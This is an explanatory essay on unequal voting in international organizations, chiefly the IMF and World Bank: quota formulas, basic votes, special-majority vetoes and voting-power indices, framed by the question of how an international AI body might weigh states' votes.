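# Weighted voting, executive boards and double majorities in universal international organizations, and whether they could fit AI

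## Why some international organizations give states unequal votes

States create international organizations by treaty and run them together. Some are universal, meaning that any state may join. Most universal organizations give each member one vote. A few of the most powerful, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, give more say to capable states, which are those with an outsized share of the money, technology or resource that the organization deals with. Anyone designing a world organization for artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to choose between equal and unequal votes, because two or three countries hold most of the capability.

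One argument for unequal votes is that under one state, one vote, a majority of states with little capability can pass decisions that only a few states would have to carry out or pay for. In 1966 the developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to set up a UN Capital Development Fund, which they would control. According to *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980), the fund failed partly because the rich countries objected to its voting structure and withheld their money. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes less open resistance, in which large states take less part in an organization or work behind the scenes to undo its decisions. Requiring unanimity removes this danger, but it lets any single member block all the others, even one with little connection to the problem.

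### Sovereign equality

Equal voting rests on the doctrine of sovereign equality, which holds that all states have the same legal standing. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter makes this doctrine the basis of the United Nations. Zamora explains that traditional international law attached two rules to it. Each state has an equal voice, and no state is bound by an obligation it has not accepted. The General Assembly kept the equal voice but dropped the need for every state's consent, while the IMF dropped both.

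Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, then head of the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, argued in 1978 that equality between states is a matter of justice. The richest and the poorest citizen have the same vote in a national election, and he thought states should be equal in the same way. But a state is a group of people, and the researchers Barrett and Newcombe concluded in 1968 that if equality between people is what matters, populous countries should have more votes than small ones. Zamora, who sets out both arguments, notes that population still gives no reason to favour a rich country over a poor one of the same size. He thinks governments gradually accepted such distinctions because international bodies did not function without them.

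How much an unequal vote matters depends on which body holds the vote and what the result leads to. Every member sits in the plenary body, usually a general conference or assembly that meets occasionally. Between its meetings, a smaller executive board takes most decisions. *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990) describes how the IMF's plenary body has always delegated its powers to the executive board, apart from a reserved list such as admitting members. The same name can refer to either kind of body. The IMF's Board of Governors is its plenary body, while the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an executive board of 35 members.

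Powerful states accept equal votes much more readily when decisions are only recommendations, which members may ignore, than when members have a legal duty to comply, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note from a series on whether governments should develop advanced AI jointly. The majority in the UN General Assembly often outvotes a minority of powerful states. The note argues that those states expected this and made sure that the Assembly's resolutions would not bind them. The Security Council can bind every UN member, and its voting rule is much stricter. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. Western powers also accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty, which was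 mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave.

### The cost of deciding and the risk of being exploited

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) reduces the choice of a voting rule to a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and payments to reluctant members needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are the losses that a winning coalition can impose on the members it outvotes. Raising the threshold, the share of votes needed to pass a decision, increases decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because a coalition can outvote fewer states.

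Suppose ten states vote on a rule that would gain nine of them 10 each and cost the tenth 50. The group would gain 40 overall, which makes the rule Kaldor-Hicks efficient, meaning that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Under simple majority voting, the rule passes at once. Under unanimity, the tenth state blocks it unless the others pay it at least 50, and payments between governments are expensive to arrange. Each of the nine winners can also block the rule, even though it benefits, until another state pays for its consent. If the rule would instead cost the tenth state 120, the group would lose 30 overall, but a simple majority could still pass it.

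Holding out is a problem in practice. When some GATT members balked at new commitments in the 1990s, the major trading powers formally left the GATT and signed a new treaty creating the World Trade Organization (WTO). The other members had to join or lose the benefits of trading with them on the old terms. Posner and Sykes report that some members called this coercive but gave in.

Changing the threshold does little for the tenth state in the example. The other nine can outvote it under any threshold short of unanimity, and unanimity gives all ten the same veto. If the tenth state instead has three votes, making twelve in all, and a decision needs ten, it can block a decision alone, whereas three of the others must combine to do so. This power makes unequal votes attractive to a capable state, but the other nine will object that only they can now be outvoted.

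Posner and Sykes find every existing system unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of designing a good one more than they blame the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a voter can buy extra votes on an issue at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. They concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

One thing missing from the trade-off as I have put it in numbers is enforcement.

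No world police force makes a sovereign state obey a vote it lost. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) modeled organizations whose members follow a decision only if it is in their interest, and found that unanimity was the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Weak states worry that strong ones will write the rules and later change them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that a treaty right to leave is more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak members.

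### From unanimity to Bretton Woods

Early international bodies decided unanimously. During the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still held that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous".

During the nineteenth century, governments set up technical unions to run shared services such as post and telegraphs, and many of these already made decisions by majority vote. Unanimity was impractical for routine business, the unions had too little authority to threaten anyone, and the technical experts who staffed them minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. The League of Nations kept unanimity for important questions but gradually moved towards majority rule in practice.

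Zamora traces weighted voting, in which members cast different numbers of votes, to the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, established in 1804, whose members used it to choose a chief inspector. In some later bodies, such as the International Institute of Agriculture, each state chose its own class of financial contribution and got votes to match. Gianaris dates weighted voting to the years after the Second World War, but Zamora's dating is more convincing because he cites specific institutions.

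Between the wars, weighted voting spread to organizations that managed trade in a single commodity. The International Wheat Agreement became the model for most of them. It gave exporters and importers the same total number of votes, and within each group the bigger traders had more. Weighted voting suited these organizations because they had a narrow job and everyone could agree on what to measure, which was exports and imports.

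In 1944 the conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, founded the IMF and the World Bank with votes tied to economic strength. The United States supplied about a third of the money for both. Unlike in the Institute of Agriculture, a state could not choose its level of contribution; the IMF used a formula to calculate each member's relative economic strength. Elsewhere in the UN system, governments mostly kept equal votes. Where they wanted a safeguard, they preferred special majorities, which set a threshold above one half for listed decisions.

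Decolonization then brought many new states into the plenary bodies, and in the 1960s and 1970s these states challenged how votes were weighted. In the UN's 1974 programme for a New International Economic Order, and again in their Manila Declaration of 1976, developing countries called for a larger share of the votes at the IMF and World Bank. Also in 1976, they tried and failed to get one state, one vote in the new International Fund for Agricultural Development. The compromise gave 600 votes to each of three groups: the developed countries, the oil exporters of OPEC and the other developing countries. By Zamora's figures, the last group had pledged about $9 million of roughly $1 billion, so it got a third of the votes with under 1% of the pledges. It still declared that it would keep fighting for equal votes everywhere.

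Arab states weighted the votes when they founded the Arab Monetary Fund, so the objection was not to weighted voting itself. The fund's two largest contributors, Saudi Arabia and Algeria, held a quarter of the votes. A few countries wanted equal votes in the Asian and African Development Banks, but the others did not take the idea seriously. The African bank at first excluded developed countries to escape their influence, and then had trouble raising private capital without them.

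### How common unequal votes are

The best count comes from *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015), which coded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1944 and 2005 and sorted them into three types. States have equal votes under both unanimity and majority rule, but only unanimity lets a single state block a decision alone. Under weighted voting, members have unequal votes and unequal power to block. Forethought rounds the result to about 45% majority, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted. Nine of the organizations had no voting rule at their founding.

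That 20% is concentrated in a few kinds of organization. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being a commodity organization raises it by 30. Having a major power among the founders adds only 8 points. Security organizations tend to require unanimity. For universal organizations, size also matters a great deal. If an organization is not about security or economics and has no major power among its founders, the model's estimated chance of unanimity is about 50% with five founding members and near zero with more than forty, when the chance of majority rule exceeds 90%. Unless they are creating a bank, founders of a large organization who want weighted votes are therefore departing from the usual pattern.

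Blake and Payton found no voting rule for 68 further organizations. These were less likely to be economic or to have a major power as a founder, so the true share of weighted voting is probably somewhat lower than in their count. They also coded only the supreme body of each organization, normally the plenary, so their data leave out seats reserved for capable states on executive boards.

Gould (2016) makes a more serious complaint in *What Consensus?*, a draft paper covering 219 organizations. Blake and Payton treat consensus as a form of unanimity, but Gould counts it separately because consensus reliably means only that nobody takes a vote. By her count, unanimity is the rarest rule. Consensus was the main rule in 27.2% of the organizations founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012.

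Voting weights matter at the IMF even though members seldom vote. The chairman of its executive board looks for the "sense of the meeting", a position backed by directors who have enough votes to carry it. Staff at the Inter-American Development Bank, which also decides mostly by consensus, have seen loan proposals withdrawn because they would have lost a formal vote. Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence. The political scientist Richard Steinberg, whose work Gould discusses, argued that powerful states in the GATT and WTO exercise "invisible weighted voting" behind a consensus rule. Formal weights are one of several sources of power, but they are the one that founders can write into a treaty.

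### Three devices

Founders who want to give capable states more say have three main devices. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, and the IMF and World Bank base the number on economic and financial weight. Reserved seats give certain states a place on the board that makes decisions. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board fills some of the next Board's seats with the members most advanced in nuclear technology. A double majority requires a decision to win a majority in each of two groups. In the Montreal Protocol's fund for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, a contested decision needs a majority of donor countries and a majority of recipients. Founders can also combine these devices, as in the commodity agreements, which put exporters and importers in two chambers whose votes were counted separately and gave the largest traders in each chamber more votes.

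## Votes set by a formula at the IMF and World Bank

The IMF lends to countries that are struggling to pay their foreign bills, and most of the money comes from its members. Each member is assigned a quota, its financial share in the IMF. According to an April statement by the IMF (2026), the quota determines how much a member must pay in, most of its votes, and its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the IMF hands out. It also guides how much the member may borrow. The SDR is a reserve asset that the IMF created and also uses as its unit of account. One SDR was worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024.

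Arguments about votes at the IMF are therefore also about how much each government pays in and how much it can borrow. A government that wants more votes must put in more money, and one that expects to borrow wants a bigger quota even if it doesn't care about voting.

### The 2008 formula

Members agreed the present formula in 2008, to replace a set of five. The IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) gives it as:

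CQS = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

CQS is the member's calculated quota share. Each of the four variables is the member's share of the world total.

| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Y, gross domestic product (GDP) | 50% | Size of the economy, averaged over three years: 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices between countries |
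| O, openness | 30% | Payments plus receipts across the border for goods, services, income and transfers, as a yearly average over five years |
| V, variability | 15% | How much current receipts and net capital flows swing: their standard deviation from a centred three-year trend, over thirteen years |
| R, reserves | 5% | Official holdings of foreign currency, gold, SDRs and claims on the IMF, averaged over twelve months |

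Suppose a country has 10% of the world's blended GDP, 6% of its openness, 8% of its variability and 4% of its reserves. Its weighted sum is 5 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.2, or 8.2%. The IMF then raises each country's sum to the power of 0.95, which narrows the gaps between countries. For example, a weighted sum of 20% is 2,000 times as large as one of 0.01%, but the exponent reduces that ratio to about 1,370. The resulting figures no longer add up to 100%, so the IMF rescales them.

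The variables were chosen for competing reasons. GDP at market rates suits an institution that lends actual dollars and euros, while GDP at PPP better measures how much an economy produces and gives more weight to poorer countries, where local services are cheap. Variability was meant to show which countries might need a loan. The formula is thus meant to credit a country both for being likely to borrow and for being able to lend.

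It does the first of these badly. The G20's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note that Brazil wrote while chairing that group of large economies, reports that variability is a poor guide to who will need money. Variability also overlaps heavily with openness and tends to favour small and medium-sized open economies, most of them rich. Openness is also flawed because it counts gross flows, so a component that crosses a border, goes into a car and crosses back is counted twice. Trade inside a currency union such as the euro area counts too. Brazil is hardly neutral, since emerging economies have long pressed for more weight on GDP, but IMF staff make the same technical complaints about variability in their own reports.

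### Why actual quotas differ from calculated ones

The formula is only advisory. The Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, contain no rule for setting quotas. Gianaris cites an account in which the IMF's founders set the first quotas case by case, according to each country's political power at the time.

Under the Articles, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces in their current form, any change in quotas needs 85% of the total votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. A country whose economy has shrunk relative to the others can therefore keep its old quota. Its share falls only if other quotas grow faster. If every quota rises in the same proportion, as members agreed for the first time in 2023, shares stay the same.

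The 2008 reform shows how much countries bargain around the formula. Ireland and Luxembourg, which have small, very open economies, were among the countries substantially under-represented under the new formula. Both agreed to give up part of the increase they were due. The United States took only enough to preserve its existing voting share, and Germany, Italy and Japan also took less than they were due. Emerging and developing economies whose share of world GDP at PPP was more than 75% above their quota share got an increase of at least 40%, whatever the formula gave them. In all, 54 countries received special increases, and the IMF conceded that many quotas were still considerably out of line.

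### From a quota to a number of votes

Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota. It also gets an equal share of the basic votes, which the Articles set at 5.502% of all votes.

IMF members had 5,041,052 votes in total on 30 April 2025, according to the vote table in a file of annual-report appendices that opens with the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025). Dividing 5.502% of these, or about 277,359 votes, equally among 191 members gives each 1,452 after rounding. The calculations for the largest member and for Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, follow.

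| | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | SDR 82,994.2 million | SDR 2.5 million |
| Votes from quota | 829,942 | 25 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 831,394 | 1,477 |
| Share of all votes | 16.49% | 0.03% |

The American quota is about 33,000 times Tuvalu's, but the United States has only 563 times as many votes. Basic votes make up 98% of Tuvalu's total. They reduce the American share of votes by a little under one percentage point, from the 17.4% it would be if votes came from quotas alone. Any member with a below-average quota gains from basic votes, though the gain is small for a mid-sized economy.

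The United States insisted on basic votes from the start. According to Gianaris, its planners wanted to give each country 100 votes plus one for every $1 million of quota. The final agreement gave each country 250 votes plus one for every $100,000. This was less generous to small states despite the larger number of basic votes, because those votes were now worth as much as a quota of $25 million, compared with $100 million under the American plan.

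Basic votes then stayed at 250 per member for over sixty years while quotas grew, so their share of total votes shrank. At the quotas proposed in 2008, 250 votes per member would have made up about 1.9% of the total. The 2008 reform tripled basic votes and, more importantly, set them at a fixed percentage of total votes, so they now rise automatically whenever quotas do.

### The 70% and 85% thresholds

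Most IMF decisions, including loan approvals, need only a majority of the votes cast. For many other matters, the Articles require a special majority of the total voting power, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against a proposal.

The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) sorts the main decisions that need a special majority by threshold. Decisions about the terms of business, such as the rate the IMF charges borrowers, the interest rate on SDRs and the postponement of a repayment, need 70% of the votes, as does suspending a member's voting rights. Changes in quotas, new allocations of SDRs, sales of gold and changes to the standard repayment periods need 85%. Amending the Articles needs three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, and expelling a member needs a majority of the governors who together hold 85% of the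 votes.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes, so it can block any decision that needs 85%, since the other 190 members together have only 83.51%. No other member can do this alone. Japan (6.14%) and China (6.08%) would fall short together, but they could block a decision with Germany (5.31%). When a decision needs 70%, blocking it takes more than 30% of the votes, and the United States would need at least three partners. Its veto covers changes to the IMF's size and constitution but not loans, so on everyday lending it needs allies like any other member. Researchers use power indices to calculate how often its votes would change an outcome.

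The negotiators disagreed about the thresholds from the beginning. Harry Dexter White, the American negotiator, proposed special majorities of 80% for many important decisions so that the United States could block those it disliked. He also offered to cap any member at 25% of the votes, probably to soften the proposal. John Maynard Keynes, negotiating for Britain, wanted simple majorities because he did not want other countries restricting Britain's freedom of action. They compromised on special majorities for a limited set of decisions. The original Articles, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four-fifths of the total votes to change quotas. The United States then had about 33% of the votes, more than the roughly 20% it needed to block a change.

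As other economies recovered, the American share fell and the threshold rose, but the two changes did not always coincide. When the First Amendment to the Articles, in force from 1969, introduced the 85% threshold for quota changes that follow a general review, the United States still held more than 20% and would have kept its veto under the old four-fifths rule. The link is clearer in the Second Amendment, in force from 1978. Gianaris reports that the United States accepted a quota share below 20%, to make room for the oil exporters, only after other members agreed to apply the 85% threshold to all "political" decisions, about thirty kinds in total. With a four-fifths threshold, it would have lost its veto over these decisions.

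The US share has kept falling, to 19.1% by 1990 and 16.49% now. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says the United States chose to let its share shrink to admit new members and reduce its financial commitment, but kept its veto. It can give up less than 1.5 more percentage points before losing the veto, unless members raise the threshold again, which would require an amendment.

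### One director, one block of votes

In the Board of Governors, the IMF's plenary body, every member casts its own votes. The Executive Board, which does the daily work, has 25 directors, all elected, according to the IMF, so most members don't have their own. The Articles provide for 20 directors and let the governors change the number with 85% of the votes.

Seven members each have enough votes, or few enough obligations to other members, to elect a director alone: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The rest form constituencies, which are groups of members that share one director. The smallest has two members, Russia and Syria, and the largest has seventeen, including Cameroon and Kenya. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela took no part in the 2024 election, so no director casts their votes.

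An IMF director must cast all of a constituency's votes "as a unit". Tuvalu shares a director with South Korea, Australia and twelve others. The group has 190,379 votes, of which South Korea and Australia hold 81%. If Tuvalu opposes a proposal and its director supports it, Tuvalu's 1,477 votes count in favour. The rule keeps the board manageable, since 25 directors can negotiate in a way that 191 members cannot, but it also allows a small member's votes to be cast against its wishes. The World Bank's 1944 Articles, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, bind its directors in the same way.

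The newest seat on the IMF's board, the 25th, went to sub-Saharan Africa in November 2024, but the region gained no votes. Three directors, up from two, now represent 45 African countries, which should give each director more time for each country. Together they still cast only 4.6% of the votes, less than Germany.

By mid-1971 the board had held only about thirty formal votes, 25 of them before 1954, but voting weights still affect what directors are willing to contest. When the IMF considered a $1.1 billion loan to South Africa in 1983, the directors for African countries opposed it. By Gianaris's account, they avoided a confrontation with the United States, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia, which had already declared their support.

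### How the World Bank differs

The World Bank Group has four lending, investing and insuring institutions, each with its own allocation of votes. The original, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends mainly to middle-income countries. The International Development Association (IDA) gives cheap loans and grants to the poorest countries, the International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures foreign investments against political risks.

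IBRD members hold shares instead of quotas. According to the World Bank's *Shareholder Equity*, each share carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55% of the total. Some delegations at Bretton Woods wanted votes to depend on shareholding alone, as in a commercial bank. The founders settled on the IMF's system only a few days before the conference ended.

IMF members pay their quotas in full, mostly in their own currencies, whereas most of the subscription behind a member's votes at the World Bank is a guarantee. The Bank's Articles, which the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act* reproduces, make only 20% of a subscription available for ordinary operations. The Bank can call on the other 80% only if it needs the money to meet its obligations. A bigger shareholding also does not entitle a country to borrow more, so a poor country has less reason to want one.

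The American vote shares below come from the World Bank's *United States* and are dated between June 2025 and April 2026. The thresholds come from a Forethought note that is, by its own description, a rough survey.

| Institution | Votes come from | US share | Special majorities | What the US can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBRD | Shares and basic votes | 16.05% | 85% for amendments, 80% for more directors, 75% for more capital | Amendments |
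| IFC | Shares and basic votes | 16.96% | 85% for more capital and, with three-fifths of members, for amendments; 75% to issue shares | More capital, amendments |
| IDA | Contributions and membership votes | 9.56% | 80% and three-fifths of members for amendments, two-thirds for larger subscriptions | Nothing listed |
| MIGA | Shares and parity votes | 14.81% | Two-thirds of votes with 55% of shares for amendments and some other decisions | Nothing listed |

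The American veto is narrower at the IBRD than at the IMF. The IMF cannot raise quotas without American consent, but the IBRD's other members could in principle vote to increase its capital over American objections. The United States would then have to buy new shares or accept a smaller percentage of the votes. If its share fell to 15%, it would lose its veto over amendments.

MIGA, which opened in 1988, departs from the principle that votes depend on financial contributions. It gives every member the same number of extra "parity votes", set so that developed and developing members have equal totals as groups. This works because there are many more developing members. Suppose 25 developed members held 60,000 shares and 150 developing members held 40,000. Giving every member 160 extra votes would add 4,000 to the first group and 24,000 to the second, so each group would have 64,000.

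MIGA counts both groups' votes together, so a proposal backed by one whole group needs only a few votes from the other to pass. Parity between the groups' vote totals therefore gives neither a veto over ordinary decisions, which makes it weaker than a double majority. It does prevent the developed members from passing anything by themselves, a guarantee that borrowers lack at any institution where votes are based mainly on capital. A plausible reason for MIGA's exception is that it insures investors against the actions of host governments and could hardly work without those governments' cooperation.

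### The case for tying votes to money at risk

Creditors argue that if countries that need loans could outvote them, the borrowers could lend themselves money on easy terms. Creditors would then withhold their money, as rich countries did from the UN Capital Development Fund.

In 1944 the United States proposed applying the principle to individual loans, so that members would gain votes as others drew on their currencies and lose votes as they borrowed. Opponents replied that no member should lose votes for using the IMF as intended. The compromise, which is still in the Articles, adjusts votes only on decisions to waive the limits on borrowing or to declare a member ineligible to borrow. A member loses one vote for every SDR 400,000 it has drawn, net of repayments, up to the size of its quota, so it can lose at most a quarter of its quota votes. Argentina, the biggest borrower in the year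 to April 2025, would go from 33,325 votes to about 25,400. But the provision has hardly mattered, since only one of the thirty or so formal votes before mid-1971 required the adjustment.

Gianaris argues that weighted voting made the IMF and World Bank more effective than UN bodies with equal votes, whose recommendations on trade and finance were often ignored by governments. The comparison is weak evidence because the IMF and the Bank can lend money or withhold it, and a UN conference that issues recommendations would struggle to match their results under any voting rule.

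A bigger problem for the creditors' case is that a member's votes depend only loosely on how much money it has at risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States had committed about $112 billion to the IMF through its quota and another $76 billion through the New Arrangements to Borrow, a pool of extra credit from willing members. Only the quota commitment earns votes. Some members have proposed counting voluntary contributions in the quota formula, but several others strongly oppose this.

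Weerasinghe, a Sri Lankan central banker quoted in GlobalCapital's *Asian countries call for more room at the IMF table*, complains that emerging economies are willing to contribute more, but that the United States and European Union countries refuse the money because it would put pressure on their own shares. He speaks for one side of the dispute, but the Congressional Research Service also finds that China has increased its contributions where this has little or no effect on votes. If votes were simply given in return for money, existing shareholders would have less reason to refuse larger contributions.

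At the World Bank, the link has weakened in another way. The Bank covers its administrative costs with interest from borrowers rather than money from its shareholders, though the shareholders still back its debts.

### The borrowers' objection

The IMF usually pays out a loan in instalments, each of which depends on the government meeting economic conditions. These conditions can require major changes to domestic policy. Borrowers object that the people who live with the conditions have the least say over them, and that creditors set harsher conditions than necessary because they face few opposing votes.

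The vote table supports the first part. In the year to April 2025, 48 members drew money from the IMF or its trusts for poorer countries. They made up a quarter of the membership but had 5.9% of the votes, slightly less than China alone. Their small share of the votes does not prove that the conditions were too harsh, because that depends on the economics of each loan. But several studies that the Congressional Research Service cites suggest that American allies tend to get better terms than other countries, and a purely financial assessment of risk would not obviously produce that pattern.

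Borrowers and creditors overlapped more at first. The World Bank's first loans went to European countries rebuilding after the Second World War, several of which had large shares of the vote. Once Europe no longer needed the loans, the governments that set loan conditions could be fairly confident that they would not have to meet those conditions themselves.

Creditors could protect their money with less power than they have. A special majority for lending would let them block a reckless loan without also letting them approve loans on their own terms. But it would slow decisions in a financial crisis, when a country may have only days. Loans now need only a simple majority, which eight of the 25 directors can supply: those for the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and those for the three constituencies in which the Netherlands, Spain and Italy have the most votes.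 Together they cast 50.1% of the total, including the votes of Ukraine, Moldova, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Honduras, which all drew IMF money that year. Without those five borrowers, the eight directors would have 49.4%.

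## How much influence a share of the votes gives

Suppose three states share 100 votes. Two have 49 each, the third has 2, and a decision needs 51. Any two states can pass a decision together but none can alone, so all three are equally powerful. Small changes can end this equality. If the threshold rises to 52, the small state and one large state together fall one vote short, and the small state can no longer affect any decision. If the threshold stays at 51 but the small state gives one of its votes to a large state, that large state has 50 votes and nothing can pass without it.

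Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the outcome. It depends on the member's own votes, everybody else's votes and the threshold. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the Council of the European Economic Community until 1973 but could never change a decision with it. The other five members had two or four votes each, so their combined votes always came to an even number. A decision needed twelve votes, so Luxembourg's would have mattered only if the others had reached exactly eleven.

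A rule meant to help small members can instead reduce their power. O'Neill and Peleg imagine five states whose sizes are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10. Dividing 100 votes by size gives them 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40, and the smallest state can join the largest to reach the 51 votes needed for a decision. If the founders instead set aside 25 of the votes as basic votes, five for each state, the totals become 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest state gains two votes but loses all its power, because it and the largest state now have only 49 votes together, while the three middle states can reach 51 by themselves.

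Such accidents are unlikely in a large organization, where some coalition usually needs a small member's votes to win. But at the IMF too, the changes accompanying the Second Amendment reduced the voting weight of 38 countries while increasing their voting power, according to a calculation cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025).

### Counting swings

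Researchers measure voting power by going through every coalition that members could form and counting how often each member makes the difference. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published one such index in 1965. A member has a swing when a coalition of other members would lose without it and win with it. Its Banzhaf index is its number of swings, η, as a share of all the members' swings:

β_i = η_i / (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_n)

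In the opening example, the first large state could join four coalitions: nobody, the other large state, the small state, or both. It turns the two coalitions with a single other state from losing to winning. The other two members also have two swings each, so every member's index is 2/6, or one third.

An absolute version of the index divides a member's swings by 2^(n−1), the number of coalitions the other members can form. Here it is 2/4, or one half. This version of the index gives the probability that a member decides the result if every other member votes by tossing a fair coin.

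Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in 1954. Members join a coalition one at a time, in a random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of the n! possible orders of n members in which it is pivotal. When three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, the second to join is always pivotal. Each state comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each state's index is again one third.

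The two indices part company once the members stop being equal.

| Votes (51 needed) | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Leech prefers the Banzhaf index for international organizations. He draws on the sociologist James Coleman, who objected that the Shapley-Shubik index treats a vote as a way to divide a prize among the winners. But most decisions lead to an action with fixed consequences for every member, including those that voted against it. Leech had also compared the indices using votes in joint stock companies, where independent evidence matched the Banzhaf results and contradicted the others.

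### Penrose's square root

The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had worked out the absolute version of the Banzhaf index in 1946. His best-known result is that a citizen's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of voters. Suppose a country with n voters decides by simple majority, and each votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. One voter decides the result only when the others split evenly, which for large n has a probability of about √(2/(πn)). This is 0.08% with a million voters and 0.008% with a hundred million.

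Suppose each country's representative on an international council follows the majority at home. A citizen's influence on the council is then the chance of deciding the national vote multiplied by the chance that the country decides the council's vote. For all citizens to have the same influence, each country's voting power must be proportional to the square root of its population. A country with a hundred times another's population should have ten times its voting power. Barrett and Newcombe's view that populous countries deserve more votes therefore doesn't settle how many more they should have.

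The rule assumes that citizens vote independently and that their government follows the majority. But citizens of one country share an economy and often the same news, so their votes tend to move together. If national opinion leans to one side by an unpredictable amount, near-ties become much rarer in large countries. A citizen's chance of deciding the outcome then falls in inverse proportion to population, and the same reasoning leads back to power in proportion to population. Many governments don't follow a majority at home. The rule also aims at equality between people, whereas the IMF's stated principle is to match power to financial contributions.

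### The IMF at 50% and at 85%

Leech calculated Banzhaf indices for the IMF's Board of Governors from the 1999 votes, and Petróczy did the same with the current votes of all 191 members. All figures below are percentages.

| Member | Votes, 1999 | Power at 50% | Power at 85% | Votes, 2025 | Power at 50% | Power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55 | 25.40 | 3.57 | 16.49 | 23.26 | 2.91 |
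| Japan | 6.30 | 5.55 | 3.57 | 6.14 | 5.54 | 2.91 |
| China | 2.22 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 6.08 | 5.49 | 2.91 |
| India | 1.98 | 1.80 | 2.54 | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.73 |

When a decision needs a simple majority, the United States has far more power than its votes suggest, and the other large members have slightly less. This is because the votes of many smaller members partly cancel out. A rough calculation from today's weights shows that if all the other members voted yes or no at random, the two sides would typically differ by about 14% of the total vote. The American block of 16.49% is larger than that gap, so it would decide the outcome about three times in four. Japan has over a third as many votes as the United States but would decide far fewer outcomes, because its block is small compared with the usual gap and the American block often outweighs it.

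The United States held 17.55% of the votes in the IMF in 1999. Leech found that the IMF would have had to cut that share to 14.06% to give the country 17.55% of the voting power. For decisions that require 85% of the votes, the IMF would have had to raise the share to 69.78%.

The second figure is low even though the United States can veto those decisions alone, because the Banzhaf index measures shares of power, and at 85% almost every large member can defeat a coalition that barely reaches the threshold. To separate the power to block from the power to win, Leech used three measures devised by Coleman. The organization's power to act is the proportion of all possible coalitions that win. A member's power to prevent action is the proportion of winning coalitions that would lose if it left, and its power to initiate action is the proportion of losing coalitions that would win if it joined.

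| Threshold | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 60% | 0.219 | 0.983 | 0.276 | 0.411 | 0.116 |
| 70% | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| 85% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.00001 |

When a decision needs 85% of the votes, about one in 80,000 possible coalitions can pass it. The United States can then block any proposal, compared with a 76% chance of blocking under a simple majority, but it loses nearly all its ability to get a proposal passed. Leech concludes that the United States loses more than it gains and advises the IMF to decide everything by simple majority. Keynes warned of the same problem in the House of Lords in 1943, saying that under the American plan the gold-producing countries might be able to stop the United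 States from raising the gold value of the dollar.

I find the advice less convincing than the arithmetic. A government content with the present rules has little use for the power to change them. The decisions that need 85% of the votes include changes to quotas and to the treaty, and the United States probably has more to lose than to gain from most of these decisions.

Petróczy suggests adjusting the threshold instead of the weights, which governments find hard to renegotiate. Voting power matches vote shares most closely at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on how one measures the difference. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power, close to its 16.49% of the votes. But only 26% of coalitions would win, compared with about half under a simple majority.

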